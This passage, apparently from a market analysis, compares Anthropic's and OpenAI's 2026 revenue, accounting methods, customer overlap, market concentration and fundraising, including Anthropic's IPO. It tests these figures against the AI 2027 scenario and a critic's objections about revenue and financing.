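A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net booking would lower its revenue by only 6% to 10%. Reuters' analysis supports this, since cloud partners brought in about half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and kept about 16% of that half, or about 8% of the total.

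OpenAI's adjustment is much bigger, and a similar cut can't explain it. A 16% cut would be worth $20 billion only if partners sold $125 billion of OpenAI's products a year, far more than OpenAI's entire sales. Either its partners keep a much larger share of each sale or OpenAI leaves some partner sales out altogether. FutureSearch wrote in 2025 that Microsoft might keep as much as 80% of sales through its cloud, and Reuters reported that OpenAI doesn't count sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Dong adds that investors who tried to compare the two companies on the same basis decided they lacked the information to do so accurately.

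The comparison below is therefore rough. It uses Anthropic's run rate at the end of October and assumes that OpenAI's gross figure has stayed flat since September, as its net figure has.

| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As each company counts | $81 billion | $50 billion | 1.6 |
| Both gross | $81 billion | $70 billion | 1.2 |
| Both net | $73–76 billion | $50 billion | 1.5 |

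Gross revenue better measures customer demand for each company's models. Net revenue is closer to what the developer can spend on compute, because it excludes the partner's cut. So Anthropic's lead is modest in customer demand and larger in money to spend.

### How the forecasts have held up

Dean's scenario gave the leading company $45 billion in revenue for 2026 and a year-end run rate of $50 billion. Anthropic was on course to beat the revenue figure, and OpenAI was heading for about $35 billion. Anthropic passed the $50 billion run rate in early summer, and OpenAI roughly reached it in September. Dean slightly underestimated the leader, and OpenAI, in second place, has almost kept up with the scenario's figures for the leader.

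FutureSearch's path to $100 billion, which looked extreme at the time, has also proved realistic. Revenue growing at a constant rate from $7 billion in early 2025 to $99 billion in June 2027 would reach $46 billion to $49 billion by the end of October 2026. OpenAI was on that path until its growth stalled, and Anthropic was about six months ahead of the path. OpenAI also passed FutureSearch's middle forecast for mid-2027, $39 billion, about ten months early, probably mainly because of coding agents, which that forecast had left out.

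The critic's first objection now looks weak as a claim about the industry. Reuters' sources expect Anthropic's run rate to reach $100 billion by the end of 2026. To book $140 billion in 2027, the company would then have to slightly less than double its run rate during the year. That is no longer a wild projection, but it isn't guaranteed, since even reaching $100 billion in time would take two more months almost as good as October. The objection still looks reasonable for OpenAI, the company the critic had in mind. If OpenAI started 2027 at a run rate of $50 billion, it would have to grow about sixfold during the year to book the same amount.

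The near-monopoly objection was half right. No company has a monopoly in agents, and OpenAI didn't take the market that FutureSearch's breakdown gave it. But the market grew large enough for two companies to reach revenue on this scale without a monopoly. Dean was right about that, although in his story the large market share belongs to a company with a clear lead over its rivals.

### Better models or wider use

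Whether this growth continues depends on where it comes from. In a 2026 model, the AI Futures Project ties revenue directly to capability: revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines models' results on many tests into one score. For a rise of *d* points, that means

new revenue = old revenue × 10^(*d*/15)

Each point adds about 17% to revenue, so revenue doubles every 4.5 points. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew by a factor of 3.5 between the start of 2026 and August, equivalent to a gain of about 8 points under this formula.

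With this rule, anyone who can project the index can also project sales. But both series have risen over the same few years, and two rising series are easy to fit to each other. The fit can't show how much of the revenue came from better models and how much came from people adopting models that already existed.

The distinction between growth from progress and growth from diffusion, the spread of a product to new users, is central for You and Bye. Growth from progress continues for as long as the models improve, while growth from diffusion slows a lot after a few years. They think both have contributed. If progress stopped tomorrow, they would expect revenue to keep growing for a while through diffusion. Taken literally, the AI Futures Project's formula implies that revenue would stop growing at once.

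Leading developers' revenue seems to have grown in steps. GPT-3, OpenAI's model before ChatGPT, earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised OpenAI's annualized revenue to $1 billion in 2023, after which growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents then started another period of rapid growth. Each step seems to have opened a new market that took time to fill, so a revenue forecast depends on how many such steps remain. These could include large projects that an agent can finish alone and office work outside programming.

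You and Bye also add the two companies' revenue together, because part of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with OpenAI. Their combined run rate tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026 and to about $131 billion by the end of October. That last rise, 25% in roughly three months, would be very fast in almost any other industry, but it is much slower than the growth earlier in the year. The slowdown is consistent with the market for coding agents starting to fill, though one quarter is too short to be sure.

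OpenAI's revenue stayed flat in the autumn despite the release of a new model, which also counts against a tight link between capability and sales at a single company. Parekh found OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models level on the capability index, yet Anthropic's net revenue is about 1.5 times OpenAI's. Under the AI Futures Project's formula, a revenue difference that large should correspond to a gap of 2.6 points on the index. The formula may describe the whole industry's growth reasonably well, but buyers choose between companies based on price, habit and how well a model does their particular job, none of which the index measures.

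### The level of revenue and its concentration

The optimistic forecasts of 2025 were more accurate about the level of revenue than the cautious ones. A leading developer can pass $50 billion a year in 2026, and could reach $140 billion in 2027 if it keeps growing at about Anthropic's recent pace.

Revenue is also concentrated, but in two companies. You and Bye cite an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the whole market for generative AI was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI together earned at a rate of about $100 billion a year. The larger company's share of the pair's revenue fell while revenue grew more than fourfold in ten months. OpenAI had 69% of their combined run rate at the end of 2025. Anthropic has since overtaken it and now has between 54% and 62%, depending on the accounting.

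If each company spent the same fraction of its net revenue on compute, one would spend about 1.5 times as much as the other. The same calculation for the end of September, before Anthropic's strong October, gives a ratio of 1.3.

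## Customers who buy from several AI providers

Anthropic's net revenue is about 1.5 times OpenAI's, but most of the American businesses that pay Anthropic also pay OpenAI. They can shift spending between the two without finding and vetting a new supplier, so the ratio could change quickly. AI 2027 assumes that a lead of a few months can win a large share of the market. Whether that share lasts depends on how customers divide their spending and how easily they can switch providers.

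### Several accounts, one budget

The simplest way for a company to buy from several AI providers is to sign a contract with each, so that its engineers can use Anthropic's Claude Code while its sales team uses ChatGPT. A company that builds AI into its own software can also choose a model for each task, such as a cheap one for routine questions and an expensive one for difficult questions. Some do this through OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models with one interface.

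Cloud marketplaces make it easier to add a provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's Claude alongside other companies' models, so customers can start using it under their existing contracts. Anthropic made 48% of its revenue through cloud providers in the first nine months of 2026, according to McEachran's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026).

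Consumers can use several AI apps for free. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026 and Google's Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users. The two audiences probably overlap a lot, though these totals don't show by how much. But Claude's basic paid plan costs $20 a month, and a second subscription at that price would double the bill for a product that does much the same thing. So a person may well have three AI apps and pay for one at most. The free apps still limit what the company that gets the subscription can charge.

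Companies, too, can have an account with a provider and spend little there. A business that pays OpenAI $20 a month and Anthropic $2 million a year is multi-homing, but OpenAI receives only $240 a year from it.

### How many businesses pay for more than one

The best evidence on accounts comes from Ramp, which handles card payments and invoices for American businesses. Its AI index covers more than 85,000 of them and counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). In January 2026, 16% of the businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year earlier, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. About 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI.

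By spring, 52% of the businesses that used either company used both, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). The right-hand column below combines that figure with April's adoption rates, assuming the 52% also refers to April.

| Share of businesses that paid | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI only | 20% | 9% |
| Both | 16% | 23% |
| Anthropic only | 4% | 12% |

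In January, Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian thought businesses might keep two providers for different kinds of work, or try Anthropic as a second vendor and then settle on one. So far, many have kept both. In October, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for any AI, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). At least 28.6% of businesses must therefore have paid both, which is half of those that bought AI.

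Some businesses left OpenAI in the spring. Ramp also reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. Those customers can't all have left OpenAI, because on the figures above only about a third of Anthropic's customers weren't paying OpenAI in April. The other switchers had either left a different vendor or moved their main work to Claude and kept their old account.

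Ramp's data undercount Google, because many businesses get Gemini as part of a Workspace subscription, and they probably miss a lot of Claude usage that companies buy through Amazon. Ramp also sells software for managing AI spending, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

Login records show a similar pattern. Okta, which sells sign-on software, examined more than 20,000 organizations and found that most used more than one AI platform in June 2026. That threshold is low, because Okta counts Microsoft 365 as an AI platform, so a company with Microsoft's office software and ChatGPT counts as using two. Okta also benefits when companies mix vendors, because its software works with all of them.

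### How they divide the money

Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed executives at 100 of the world's largest companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. They found that 81% were using or testing three or more families of models, up from 68% less than a year before. OpenAI still received about 56% of the spending.

A rival survey, Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), gives Anthropic 40% of companies' API spending in 2025 and OpenAI 27%. Each surveyor had invested in the company that came out ahead. Wang and colleagues work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of OpenAI, and Menlo Ventures has backed both Anthropic and OpenRouter.

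Both surveys could be right, because they cover different buyers and different products. Wang and colleagues left out startups, including the AI coding companies that buy a lot of model access. Menlo's share figures cover only API spending, which leaves out much of what companies pay for ready-made products such as ChatGPT. Neither survey alone is a good guide to who leads the whole market.

The executives also predicted their own spending badly. They expected OpenAI to keep 53% of it in 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18% each, The Decoder reported. By September, Menlo put Anthropic at 55% of API spending, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%. The two sets of figures differ in coverage, which explains some of the gap, but Anthropic's total revenue also overtook OpenAI's that year.

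*Demand for LLMs*, a paper by the Boston University economist Fradkin (2025), tracks daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. Demand for a new model jumped at once and settled within a few weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced Anthropic's own previous model, with no obvious drop for competitors. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly became the most used of the models it was compared with, and none of the others lost users at the same time, so it seems to have brought in new demand.

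Fradkin also found that two popular coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, used a mix of models from different companies. An app's total can't show whether individual programmers switch between models or each stick with a favorite. Only those who switch would be quick to leave a provider.

The sample is also small and unusual. OpenRouter's revenue reached about $200,000 a day in that period, or $73 million a year, while Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated annual API spending at $8.4 billion. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which uses the same marketplace, describes its buyers as the most sensitive to price and capability. Very little stops OpenRouter's customers from switching providers, so the speed at which they switch is an upper limit for other customers.

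### A few customers bring in much of the revenue

The average business's behavior matters less than it might seem from these adoption rates. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic get from companies. The median firm on Ramp spends about $16 per employee per month on AI, while the top 1% spend a median of $10,200.

Anthropic's filing gives customer numbers by size. The counts below come from EconoTimes, except the last, which is from Sacra. They cover the year to September 2026, and each of the first three rows includes the rows above it.

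| Revenue from the customer over 12 months | Customers |
|---|---|
| At least $10 million | about 250 |
| At least $1 million | more than 1,900 |
| At least $100,000 | more than 11,900 |
| Under $100,000 | about 40 million |

Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers paid an average of $2.2 million each, for a total of $26.1 billion, or 74% of its revenue. The 40 million others paid about $230 each, a little less than a year of the $20-a-month plan costs.

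Anthropic depends most on a few customers that it doesn't name. McEachran reports that two customers each accounted for 12% of its revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10%, but the top five together accounted for about 25%, or roughly $8 billion. Sacra reports that customers outside the top five accounted for 79% of third-quarter revenue, so the top five's share fell from about 29% in the first half of the year to 21% in the third quarter.

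Even 21% is large compared with Anthropic's lead. Money that moves from the leader to its closest rival lowers one company's revenue and raises the other's. If Anthropic's revenue is 1.5 times OpenAI's, the two become equal once a sixth of Anthropic's revenue moves to OpenAI, and five customers could in principle move that much.

Contracts wouldn't do much to stop customers from switching providers. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue not yet booked, less than the $17 billion of revenue it earned in the third quarter alone. Usage charges make up 79% of its revenue, and they fall as soon as a customer uses less. Anthropic has committed far more to its own suppliers, including about $70.7 billion due within twelve months.

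### An example with the Herfindahl index

The Herfindahl index measures how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squared market shares of all the sellers:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

When market shares are measured in percent, the index ranges from near 0 for a market of many tiny sellers to 10,000 for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same concentration.

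Suppose 100 companies each spend $1 million a year on AI, and all of them have accounts with developers A, B and C.

| How the companies spend | A | B | C | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3,333 |
| Mostly on A, which has the best model | 80% | 10% | 10% | 6,600 |
| Mostly on B, after it releases a better one | 10% | 80% | 10% | 6,600 |

Every company buys from several providers in all three rows. When they start sending most of their money to A, the index doubles to 6,600, even though nobody has closed an account. After B releases a better model, the index is still 6,600, but A has lost seven eighths of its revenue. A high index therefore shows that the leader is large, but not that its position is safe.

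Menlo's shares of API spending show the real market moving toward the second row.

| Share of companies' API spending | 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| Others | 12% | 5% |
| Herfindahl index | about 2,800 | about 4,100 |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration rose from a level equivalent to 3.6 equal-sized sellers to one equivalent to 2.4. Both levels are above 1,800, the point at which the 2023 US merger guidelines count a market as highly concentrated. Anthropic and OpenAI both gained share at the expense of Google and the smaller sellers. The ratio of the largest seller's share to the second largest's rose from about 1.5 to 1.8.

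*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of what developers charge for running their models, finds that concentration fell over a longer period, with the index dropping from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. The two results can both be right, because OpenAI dominated the early market and then lost ground to several competitors, before Anthropic pulled ahead of the group. Part of the difference also arises because the sources measure different things. Open-source models account for 19% of companies' usage in Menlo's data but only 4% of their spending, so a market can look much more concentrated in dollars than in usage.

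Real customers also don't put all their money on whichever model tests best. When Fradkin collected his data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and solved 60.4% of the problems on a coding test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and solved 72.9%, yet Claude had more users on OpenRouter. Fradkin concluded that models differ in ways that some buyers value more than others, so a developer can sell at a good price without having the best model. (Gemini 2.5 Pro was brand new and its free version had strict usage limits, so this isn't a perfect comparison.)

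A similar thing happened in July 2026 after Anthropic released Fable 5, which Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* describes as the best model ever to reach the market. In its first month, Fable 5 took only 11.4% of businesses' spending on Anthropic's models. It cost about twice as much as OpenAI's top model, and many customers seem to have decided that cheaper models were good enough, though one month is a short time to judge an expensive new product. By October, the top models from both companies (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) together took 69.5% of spending in Ramp's data. Most spending therefore goes to the few best models, but having the best one doesn't bring in the 80% share in the example.

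### What keeps customers and what lets them leave

Customers who use one product for a long time build up a lot of work in it. Claude stores project files, memories of past conversations, and Skills, which are reusable instructions for recurring tasks. A company can copy its documents to another provider, but it has to rewrite and test the instructions that made the old model work well.

Agents make switching providers even harder because companies connect them to other systems. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that Claude Code is so embedded in customers' procedures for testing and releasing software that swapping the model wouldn't displace it. On this view, a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months, but switching remains difficult. Security teams also have to approve a new supplier and check how it handles data. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence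 Capital* also expects companies to switch more slowly once they have validated an integration.

Large buyers negotiate their own contracts, and volume discounts give them a reason not to split their orders. Google includes Gemini in Workspace and Microsoft builds Copilot into its office software, so many employees use the assistant they already have. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 65% of companies preferred a product from an existing supplier when one was available. This kind of lock-in helps Google and Microsoft more than OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is a poor explanation for OpenAI's or Anthropic's lead.

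Switching providers is easy in other respects. Models take in text and return text, so a service like OpenRouter lets a developer change models without rewriting the connection. Anthropic's own Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data, makes some of those connections easier to reuse. Kharazian wrote in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does the same tasks more cheaply and that switching costs are minimal. Frequent releases also give customers regular reasons to compare providers.

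When one company cuts its prices, the other usually has to respond. Both announced cuts in late summer 2026, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that the average price businesses paid per million tokens had fallen 41% from its March peak. Part of that drop came from customers choosing cheaper models, and some companies had made a standard model the default for all their staff. Customers have less reason to leave when prices match, but the leader then cannot charge much more than its rival.

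A customer may also leave because its supplier has become a competitor. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites.

Figures on how often businesses switch AI vendors seem to conflict. Of the 150 technical decision-makers that Menlo Ventures surveyed in mid-2025, only 11% had changed vendors in the past year. Another 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor, and 23% hadn't changed models at all. But in January 2026, Ramp found that about 4% of OpenAI's business customers canceled their subscriptions or contracts each month, as did about the same share of Anthropic's. At that rate, 39% of customers would leave within a year.

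Customer size probably explains much of the difference. Menlo's respondents were building products on the models, while many of Ramp's businesses have only a few subscriptions, which are easy to cancel. Providers retain revenue much better than they retain accounts. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much in total, even after subtracting those who left.

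### How growth weakens a lead

Market shares can change quickly even when hardly any customers switch providers. Menlo estimates that companies' spending on using AI grew 5.4-fold in the year to September 2026, so more than four-fifths of the new total was new money that customers could spend with any provider.

Suppose a developer has a share *s* of a market that grows by a factor *g*. It keeps every dollar it had and wins a share *n* of the new spending. Its new share of the market is:

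(*s* + *n*(*g* − 1)) / *g*

Loyal customers protect a leader's market share much better when the market grows slowly. A developer that starts the year with 50% of the market and wins a quarter of the new spending ends the year with 30% if the market grows 5.4-fold. It ends with 35% if the market grows 2.4-fold, roughly the pace at which Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue was growing in autumn 2026, and with 46% if the market grows by only 20%.

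A lead therefore becomes more valuable as growth slows. Growth may already be slowing, since Kharazian found that business spending on AI rose only 1.65% in October 2026, or about 22% at an annual rate. But Ramp's businesses aren't typical of Anthropic's customers. Their token spending with Anthropic rose 0.5% that month, while Anthropic's total run rate rose 14%.

### Does a lead of some months last?

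OpenAI's early lead, the longest so far, lasted around a year, compared with the three to nine months that OpenBrain has in AI 2027. OpenAI had half of the enterprise market at the end of 2023, helped by the release of GPT-4 in March. Its share fell to 34% in 2024 as some companies switched to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a Menlo survey that Willison (2024) quotes. By mid-2025 it was 25%, half of what it had been about eighteen months earlier. OpenAI's revenue grew rapidly throughout, so it declined only relative to its rivals.

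Anthropic's rise shows how fast the ranking of AI providers can change. These are the shares of businesses on Ramp that paid each company. The October 2025 figures come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*.

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| July 2026 | 43.5% | 39.7% |
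| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

In October 2025, OpenAI had 2.5 times as many business customers as Anthropic, but six months later it had fewer. Over the full year, OpenAI's share rose by almost five percentage points, while Anthropic's more than tripled.

The case for a lasting lead rests on Anthropic's continued advantage over OpenAI in coding. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, two to three months before OpenAI's first coding agents, and more than a year later it still had the larger share of the market. Its advantage in Ramp's data grew slightly between July and October. By late November the two companies' best public models were level, so a better model at that moment can't fully explain the extra revenue. Habit and integration probably explain part of it. But Anthropic kept releasing strong models, which makes it hard to say how much of its share came from the head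 start.

That share also depends heavily on engineering teams, which accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. A developer that won 70% of their business would have half of this market without selling to anyone else, but it could lose most of that to a competitor with a better coding agent. The share of Ramp's businesses buying from SpaceX's AI division, which also sells a coding agent, rose from 4% in July to 6.3% in October.

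In AI 2027, OpenBrain doesn't need to keep its market share for long. Its story runs from early 2026 to the end of 2027, and a share that halved every eighteen months would still bring in a lot of money over that time. The claim that a lead of some months wins a large market is therefore plausible, as long as the leader keeps selling its best work.

OpenBrain holds back its newest models for the first half of 2027. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers in six months, even though OpenAI was still releasing new models. Most of OpenBrain's customers would already have accounts with its rivals, and the largest customers would have the most to gain from switching. OpenBrain would also need to earn almost twice as much per chip in 2027 as in 2026, even though the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell 21% in one month in the autumn of 2026.

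## Raising the capital and the limits of what markets will fund

A developer's customers can leave within months, but its contracts for compute run for years, so it needs investors and lenders who will provide money now and wait for a return. The leader pulls ahead of its rivals if these funders back only one company on that scale, but it may not if they back several or lose patience with all of them.

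### What each provider of money has to believe

Operating profit, the revenue left after running costs, is the simplest source of capital, because a developer has to persuade only its customers. Anthropic made an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives a projected operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter of 2026, the company's first. Anthropic warned investors that later quarters might bring losses again as payments for compute came due. The third quarter went better, with an adjusted operating profit of nearly $2 billion, a margin of 11%, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate, a full year would bring in less than $8 billion, and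 adjusted profits usually leave out some real costs, such as paying staff in shares.

In a private round, a developer sells shares to investors it picks. They can't easily resell the shares, so they have to believe that they will eventually be able to sell them at a higher price, usually on the stock market. PitchBook (2026) calculated that investors who valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 had to expect revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) of 40% to 50%. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter and calculated that a margin below 35% would cut the company's fair value by 70% to 81%. A price war could push the margin that low even if Anthropic kept all its customers.

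In an initial public offering (IPO), anyone can buy the shares and sell them the next day. Buyers need less patience, and there are far more of them, but they are still paying for revenue that is years away. Anthropic listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If the revenue that PitchBook considered necessary rises in proportion to the valuation, Anthropic would need roughly $540 billion to $700 billion in 2030 to justify the price, or seven to nine times the October run rate. It would have to grow by about 70% to 80% a year until then, which is slower than its pace in the autumn of 2026 but would have to continue for more than three years.

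Lenders get back only their money plus interest, however well the borrower does, so they judge risk differently from shareholders. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of failing completely and a 90% chance of doubling in value. Someone who buys $100 of its shares can expect $180 on average, but someone who lends it $100 at 7% can expect only about $96. Lenders therefore want borrowers that will almost certainly survive, which is why young developers mostly sell shares while established cloud companies issue bonds.

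Leases let a developer use that borrowing power indirectly. Suppose a data center owner spends $10 billion on a building full of chips and rents it to a developer for five years at $3 billion a year. Power and staff cost $0.5 billion a year, which leaves $2.5 billion. A bank lends the owner $8 billion at 7%, and the owner repays it in five equal annual installments of about $1.95 billion. If the developer stops paying after two years, the owner still owes $5.1 billion and has a building full of aging chips. Unless the owner can repay the loan from its other business, the bank is relying on the developer to survive.

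Interest rates matter little in this example. At 9%, the installment rises by only about $0.1 billion, because most of each payment on a five-year loan repays principal. The bigger danger for a developer is that banks stop lending against its contracts.

### The fundraising objection of 2025

*Comments on "AI 2027"* challenged the scenario's financing as well as its revenue. It took the roughly $4 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 and multiplied it by 2.6 each year, which gives $70 billion in 2027 and $183 billion in 2028. A company that had never made a profit would therefore need more money in 2028 than the $155 billion that venture capital funds worldwide invested in all of enterprise software in 2024.

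The critic thought investors would want profits from AI companies as they do from any other. Venture capitalists put up with losses only because software usually costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so a company that grows enough becomes profitable. An AI developer, however, pays for compute every time someone uses its model. The critic also doubted that OpenAI's investors really believed in AGI, so getting close to it without profits wouldn't persuade them to invest more. Anthropic and xAI, which had raised less, would probably run out of money before OpenAI. Google, which could fund research from its other profits, looked like the eventual winner if AI hadn't taken off by 2029.

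One of the AI 2027 forecasters replied that if AGI were close in 2027, revenue would be rising and investment would continue, perhaps at a slower rate. Another commenter pointed out that developers lose money mainly because of research. If models stopped improving, a developer could cut its research budget without falling behind, and the rest of the business might well be profitable.

The critic also overstated how hard the leader's task is in the scenario. On the critic's reading, AI 2027 implies that the leader controls about $400 billion of capex by 2027, and raising that much would be the largest financial transaction in history. But the leader Dean describes rents most of its compute, so it needs only a little over $100 billion for its own data centers. The companies it rents from have to raise the rest, and they have large profits and good credit.

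### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic priced its IPO shares at $83 each on November 18, 2026, above the expected range (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The offering raised $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Anthropic therefore raised $117.6 billion before fees in exchange for about 8% of the company.

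It was the largest listing ever, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, according to Blake (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Raises $107B at $1.5T Valuation*. (The $107 billion in that headline leaves out about $12 billion of extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy, and did.)

Anthropic didn't say in its closing announcement how it would spend the money, but compute is the obvious use. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported from the company's SEC filing that it also plans to set up its own data centers, much as OpenBrain does in late 2026.

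Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion before the listing. With the new money it has almost $250 billion, more than three times the $70.7 billion of purchase commitments and leases due in the twelve months after September. If revenue kept growing at the autumn's pace, sales over those twelve months would be about $114 billion, enough to cover the payments. If sales stayed flat at October's rate, the payments would take seven eighths of them, and Anthropic would have to draw on its cash for much of the rest of its costs.

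The filing also shows a net loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, compared with revenue of $16.3 billion for the same six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic had issued notes whose value rose with its share price, and accounting rules made it record the increase as a loss even though no cash left the company. Its cash flow for the half year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

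### How the objection fared

The critic was wrong about the sums. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May and $117.6 billion in November, about $183 billion in under six months. The critic had thought it impossible for OpenAI to spend that amount on research in 2028. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, notes that cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the May round. Venture funding for enterprise software was too small a yardstick, because stock market investors, sovereign funds and the developers' own suppliers all had far more to invest.

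In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Anintent, a website that cites TechCrunch. This disproved the prediction that OpenAI could never again raise as much as it already had. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in both revenue and valuation, and xAI gained a wealthy parent company in SpaceX, so the smaller rivals did not run out of money first either.

The argument about profit has held up better. Anthropic's largest sale of shares came after it began reporting operating profits, so its investors weren't being asked to fund endless losses. OpenAI's March round is the better counterexample, since it came only four months after HSBC forecast that the company would make no profit through 2030. Nobody has yet tested the critic's claim at the scale of 2028, when one developer might need to raise a sum like Anthropic's every year.

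Shareholders who want profit sooner can't simply vote for it. According to Anthropic's registration statement, the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the general voting power, and an independent trust can choose most of the board. Unhappy shareholders can sell, which lowers the share price and makes the next funding round more expensive, but they can't order the company to buy fewer chips.

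### A $2.5 trillion leader, or two smaller ones

AI 2027 values OpenBrain at $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic's listing price gave it 60% of that, though the shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading, which would make the company worth about $2 trillion. (The November comparison that put both developers at around $1.2 trillion fits OpenAI, but is too low for Anthropic after the listing.)

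| | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation ÷ run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, end of 2026 | $2.5 trillion | $50–75 billion | 33–50 |
| Anthropic, at its listing price | $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 19 |
| OpenAI, November 2026, net revenue | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 |
| OpenAI, November 2026, gross revenue | $1.25 trillion | $70 billion | 18 |

The range for OpenBrain's run rate covers the figure Dean states and the higher one his annual totals imply. The scenario underestimated sales and overestimated what investors would pay for them. A higher valuation lets a company raise more money for the same stake. At $2.5 trillion, selling the same 8% would have raised about $196 billion.

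In the last two columns, investors paid almost the same multiple of run-rate revenue for both companies, 19 and 18 times, with Anthropic's revenue counted gross, as the company reports it. If they had expected Anthropic to leave OpenAI far behind, they should have paid much more for each dollar of Anthropic's sales. Together the two companies were worth $2.75 trillion, slightly more than OpenBrain alone, so investors did support a valuation on the scenario's scale, but split it between two rivals.

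### OpenAI's smaller round and later listing

OpenAI found it harder to raise money that autumn. It sought up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, then accepted a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had closed only $11 billion by November 6, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The total had reached $15 billion by November 12, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), citing CNBC. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reported that sources described the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a later listing, so OpenAI may not have needed the full amount it sought.

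Accounts differ on why OpenAI didn't list in 2026. In June, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, relayed reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had turned down an earlier debut and was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September, Altman told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be an ill-advised moment to go public. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning that AI companies were moving irresponsibly fast. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether it was easier to talk about the distant future than about present concerns.

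Safety can't fully explain the delay, because reports of it came more than two months before that resignation. Price can't fully explain it either, at least not by November, when private investors were valuing the company at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's flat sales that autumn would have been awkward to show the public, but this weakness only became clear after Altman had ruled out 2026. Several reasons probably applied at different times.

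Waiting to list has disadvantages for OpenAI. PitchBook expected whichever gross margin Anthropic disclosed to become the benchmark for pricing OpenAI's shares. OpenAI also has to rely on private funding until it lists, and the delay hurt one of its main backers, the Japanese group SoftBank, which expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October. SoftBank's shares fell as much as 13% when the June reports came out, though it still joined the November round.

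### What market mood does to a developer

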